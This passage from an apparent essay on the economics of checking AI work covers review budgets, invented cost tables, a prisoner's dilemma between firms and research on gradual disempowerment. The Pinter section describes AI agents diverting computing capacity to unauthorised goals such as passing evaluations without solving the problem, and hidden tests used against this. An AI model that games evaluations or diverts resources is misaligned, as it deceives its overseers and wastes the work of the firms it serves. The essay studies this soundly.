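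Azevedo asks where to spend a limited budget. In his model, the largest share of reviewed delegation goes to tasks that the AI gets right about three quarters of the time. On easier tasks reviewers rarely find errors, and on much harder ones most of the output needs redoing.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* applies the idea to a whole economy by comparing the cost of automating a task with the cost of verifying the result. The paper uses the term "Runaway Risk Zone" for tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify. In the paper's model, only verified AI work adds to useful output. Unverified work does hidden damage that the firm using the AI doesn't pay for, so leaving work unverified becomes "privately rational". This conclusion assumes that automation gets cheaper faster than verification, because verification needs human time. AI-assisted review aims to reduce that time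 so that the cost of verification falls at least as fast.

### When checking gets cheaper

Suppose an office receives 200 draft rulings a day and has one referee, who works seven hours. Unaided, she can review 45 and catches about two wrong ones. An assistant with no blind spot cuts her time to 3.9 minutes per ruling, including corrections, so she reviews 108 and catches about five. If assistance makes checking faster and she can still find every kind of error, more decisions remain under real human control.

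Now suppose the assistant leaves 20 percent of errors unflagged and she checks only what it flags. She reviews 118 rulings a day and catches four or five wrong ones. By the contribution test, she now adds something only by dismissing false flags, because the assistant found every error she caught, even though human control has more than doubled on paper.

A model that counts every signed decision as verified would not capture this change. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* partly avoids the problem by counting any check that software can measure as ordinary execution, and only the rest as human oversight.

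*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) gives a way to calculate what an organisation loses if its reviewers' skill declines. It adds up the precision of three independent sources (baseline evidence, human capability and an automated checker) to get a total precision I. The chance of missing an error of size b is Φ(a − b√I), where a depends on the permitted rate of false alarms and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

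Suppose the baseline contributes a precision of 1, the person 3 and the checker 5, with b at 1.5 and false alarms held at 5 percent (all invented values). Together they miss 0.2 percent of errors. Without the person's contribution they miss 2.1 percent, which may seem acceptable if it allows staff cuts. But if the checker breaks down, an organisation that kept its skilled reviewer misses 9 percent of errors, and one that didn't misses 56 percent. The paper therefore derives a minimum reserve of human capability, which a firm has little reason to pay for if it plans only for days when the checker works.

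### A firm that bears a quarter of the damage

This example is invented and untested. It uses the search model with the running example's figures, except that the firm bears only a quarter of the 600 minutes lost to each escaped error, or 150 minutes. The firm therefore stops checking when the share of decisions with an undiscovered error falls to 5/(150 − 10), or 3.6 percent. An assistant cuts the detection time from 5 minutes to 1 but misses 67 percent of errors, and the reviewer checks only what it flags.

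| Per decision | No assistant | Assistant that hides 67% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Checking and repairs | 1.8 min | 0.9 min |
| Escape rate | 3.6% | 4.1% |
| Firm's share of the damage | 5.4 min | 6.1 min |
| **Firm's own cost** | **7.18 min** | **7.03 min** |
| Damage to other people | 16.1 min | 18.3 min |
| **Total cost to everyone** | **23.3 min** | **25.3 min** |

The firm adopts the assistant because it saves nine seconds per decision, while other people lose more than two minutes. If the firm had to bear all the damage, it would lose 14.4 minutes without the assistant and 23.5 with it, so it would refuse the assistant. It would refuse even if it had to bear only part of the damage, as long as that part was more than about 29 percent.

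This conflict arises only when the assistant's blind spot is between about 59 and 71 percent. Below that range, the assistant lowers both the firm's cost and the total, and above it, the firm is better off without the assistant. An assistant that hid 20 percent of errors would cut the firm's cost to 4.6 minutes and the total to 12.3. Most of the harm arises because the firm bears only a small share of the damage, which raises the total from 14.4 minutes to 23.3 even without an assistant.

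The firm could also undo the assistant's damage with about 39 seconds of ordinary searching after the flags, which would bring the escape rate back to 3.6 percent and the total down to 23.1 minutes. But the firm would gain less than three seconds per decision, so the time it takes to open the file could be enough to deter it.

### The delegation-verification dilemma

Competition makes careful review harder to sustain. A firm that does 8.9 minutes of unaided checking per decision, the amount that is best for everyone, bears a cost equivalent to 10.6 minutes of work, compared with 7.2 minutes for a rival that checks for 1.7 minutes. At $40 an hour, the difference is about $2.25 per decision.

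Suppose two such firms process each other's paperwork, so each firm bears the damage that the other doesn't pay for. The table shows one firm's cost per decision, including the harm from the other's errors.

| | Other firm checks for 8.9 min | Other firm checks for 1.7 min |
|---|---|---|
| This firm checks for 8.9 min | 14.4 min | 26.6 min |
| This firm checks for 1.7 min | 11.0 min | 23.3 min |

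The two firms are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each is better off checking briefly whatever the other does, so both end up at 23.3 minutes when they could have had 14.4.

Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, describes the same structure for people who either use AI responsibly, verifying when necessary, or delegate as much as they can. Hila assumes prisoner's dilemma payoffs rather than deriving them. The players are individual users, so the argument applies to firms only by analogy, and only if each firm suffers from the others' carelessness, as in the paperwork example.

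Hila also explains how a group could get locked into delegating. The benefit of delegating is P(n)/C + r × n, where P is the quality of the results, C the effort, n the number of people who delegate and r the advantage of working the same way as everyone else. Quality falls as more people delegate, because undetected errors spread and people get worse at judging results. Each new delegator still makes delegating more attractive if r is larger than the resulting fall in P/C. Careful users then switch because they can't keep up. Nobody has measured these quantities, so the equation shows that lock-in is possible but not that it is likely.

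Organisations can also make their reliance on AI hard to reverse. *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (2026) describes firms that redesign their dashboards around an AI's output, cut staff and let their procedures for handling exceptions lapse. Each step may be reasonable, but together they make it more expensive to bring human review back.

Hila describes two better outcomes. In one, enough people care about accuracy or understanding to keep verifying even when others don't. In the other, institutions change the incentives by requiring disclosure and audits and penalising carelessness. The two paperwork firms might manage without outside rules, since each could respond if the other's errors increased. This would be much harder for thousands of firms that rarely deal with each other.

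### Can firms buy too much verification?

*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) shows why firms needn't always check too little, despite what the examples so far suggest. In its model, firms give computing capacity to AI agents, which may divert some of it from useful work to an unauthorised task, such as passing an evaluation without solving the problem. An agent values both the firm's profit and its own score on the unauthorised task.

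Market prices partly restrain diversion. When agents divert more capacity, firms have less useful AI for their workers to use, so they want fewer workers and wages fall. Cheaper labour and scarcer AI make each remaining unit of useful AI work more profitable, which gives agents a reason to divert less. But diversion also weakens this restraint by raising the risk of a common loss that would reduce every firm's income without reducing the agents' scores. With one set of illustrative values, the economy can settle with agents diverting either 3 percent or 87 percent of capacity.

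Pinter then lets owners choose AI capacity and verification together. Verification, such as hidden tests, reduces the weight an agent gives to its score. Each owner decides how much to buy as if wages were fixed, but when all firms verify more, useful production expands and wages rise, so each owner gains less than expected. Without the common risk, owners would therefore buy slightly too much verification, and a small coordinated cut would leave people better off. The common risk has the opposite effect, because one firm's verification also protects the others. Either effect can be larger.

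Pinter finds a clearer benefit from moving a little spending from AI capacity to verification. If the common risk stayed the same, useful output would barely change, because better control would make up for the lost capacity. But agents would divert less, so the common risk would fall and people would be better off. This holds for small changes from the owners' own best choice, when the feedback from common risk isn't too strong.

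In Pinter's model, verification changes what an agent is inclined to do. The model doesn't include a person reading drafts, who might share the AI's blind spot. His main risk estimates come from the answers of four language models rather than measurements, and those answers implied that agents would divert 1 to 7 percent of capacity. His argument about wages still matters for review, because it shows that a spillover between firms can make them check too much as well as too little.

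### From less checking to less control

Some researchers think that many small decisions to review less could add up to a general loss of human influence. Kulveit and colleagues discussed this in 2025 as gradual disempowerment. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), which draws on their work, describes a process in which institutions start to treat human deliberation as inefficient because it is slower than software, so they delegate more. People then lose the capacity to judge decisions and eventually to contest them. They keep "voting rights and formal authority" but no longer hold the real power, although nobody intended this.

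The evidence gets weaker with each step. The first follows from the cost models if an organisation doesn't bear most of the harm from its errors, and the evidence from patent examiners shows that review gets more lenient when time is short. The evidence for the second consists of short experiments and a disputed study of endoscopists. The last step, in which the loss becomes permanent, is conjecture.

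*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also counts something as disempowerment only if people have lost their influence and have no realistic way to restore it. Depending on AI or temporarily handing over control isn't enough. None of the cases of weak review described earlier meets that standard, because Cigna's patients could appeal and sue, and a state can cancel a software contract.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarises the research priorities of Kulveit and colleagues, which also leave the main questions open. They want researchers to distinguish AI that adds to human abilities from AI that displaces human influence, to find the tipping points, and to measure which interventions work. The first priority is a larger-scale version of the problem of telling a reviewer who contributes from one who only signs.

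Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue more narrowly in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who use AI agents have to do their own job while supervising the agent. They get so many approval requests that they stop reading them, and long use weakens the skills they need to judge the agent's work. Developers often train models on human feedback, so poor supervision could also affect later models.

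This position paper brings together other people's studies and presents the effect on later models only as a possibility. It recommends that developers build in pauses that make people think, and that employers rotate supervisors and protect their skills. A firm would pay for these measures now, but much of the benefit might go to its customers or to the supervisor's next employer.

### When real review pays

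Markets and courts can also give firms reasons to check properly. In the illustration, raising the firm's share of the damage from 25 percent to 30 percent made it refuse the bad assistant, although it would still check too little. A court or regulator can therefore improve a firm's choice without making it pay for all the damage.

However, the firm has to be liable for wrong decisions. If the law only requires a person to approve each one, the firm can hire people to sign off and take the blame. *Intelligent AI Delegation* warns against this as a "moral crumple zone".

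The US food-benefit programme comes close to charging states directly for errors, because those whose audited error rate is too high will have to pay. This gives them a reason to buy ordinary review as well as AI flags. In Chohlas-Wood's simulation, flags alone bring only 17 of the 27 high-error jurisdictions under the threshold if reviewers correct 60 percent of real flagged errors instead of 80 percent, while flags and ordinary review together bring 24 under it. The simulation shows what would be worth buying, but states may choose differently.

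Insurance could do something similar for private firms. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* expects a market in which companies insure and guarantee the work of AI agents, and argues that the ability to verify that work will become a competitive advantage. It gives reasons for these predictions but no evidence that insurers already reward better review. An insurer that re-decided a sample of a firm's cases and based the premium on the escape rate would make the firm pay for its errors. If every firm were charged the same premium, an insured firm would bear even less of the damage from its errors than it would without insurance.

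Customers might also pay for careful review if they could recognise it. Hila cites Grossman and Milgrom's argument that when sellers can prove their quality, the good ones will, and buyers will assume the worst about the others. This works only if the proof is easy to check. A firm could publish the results of an independent audit of its decisions, but a label saying that a person reviewed them would prove very little, since Cigna could have used that label too.
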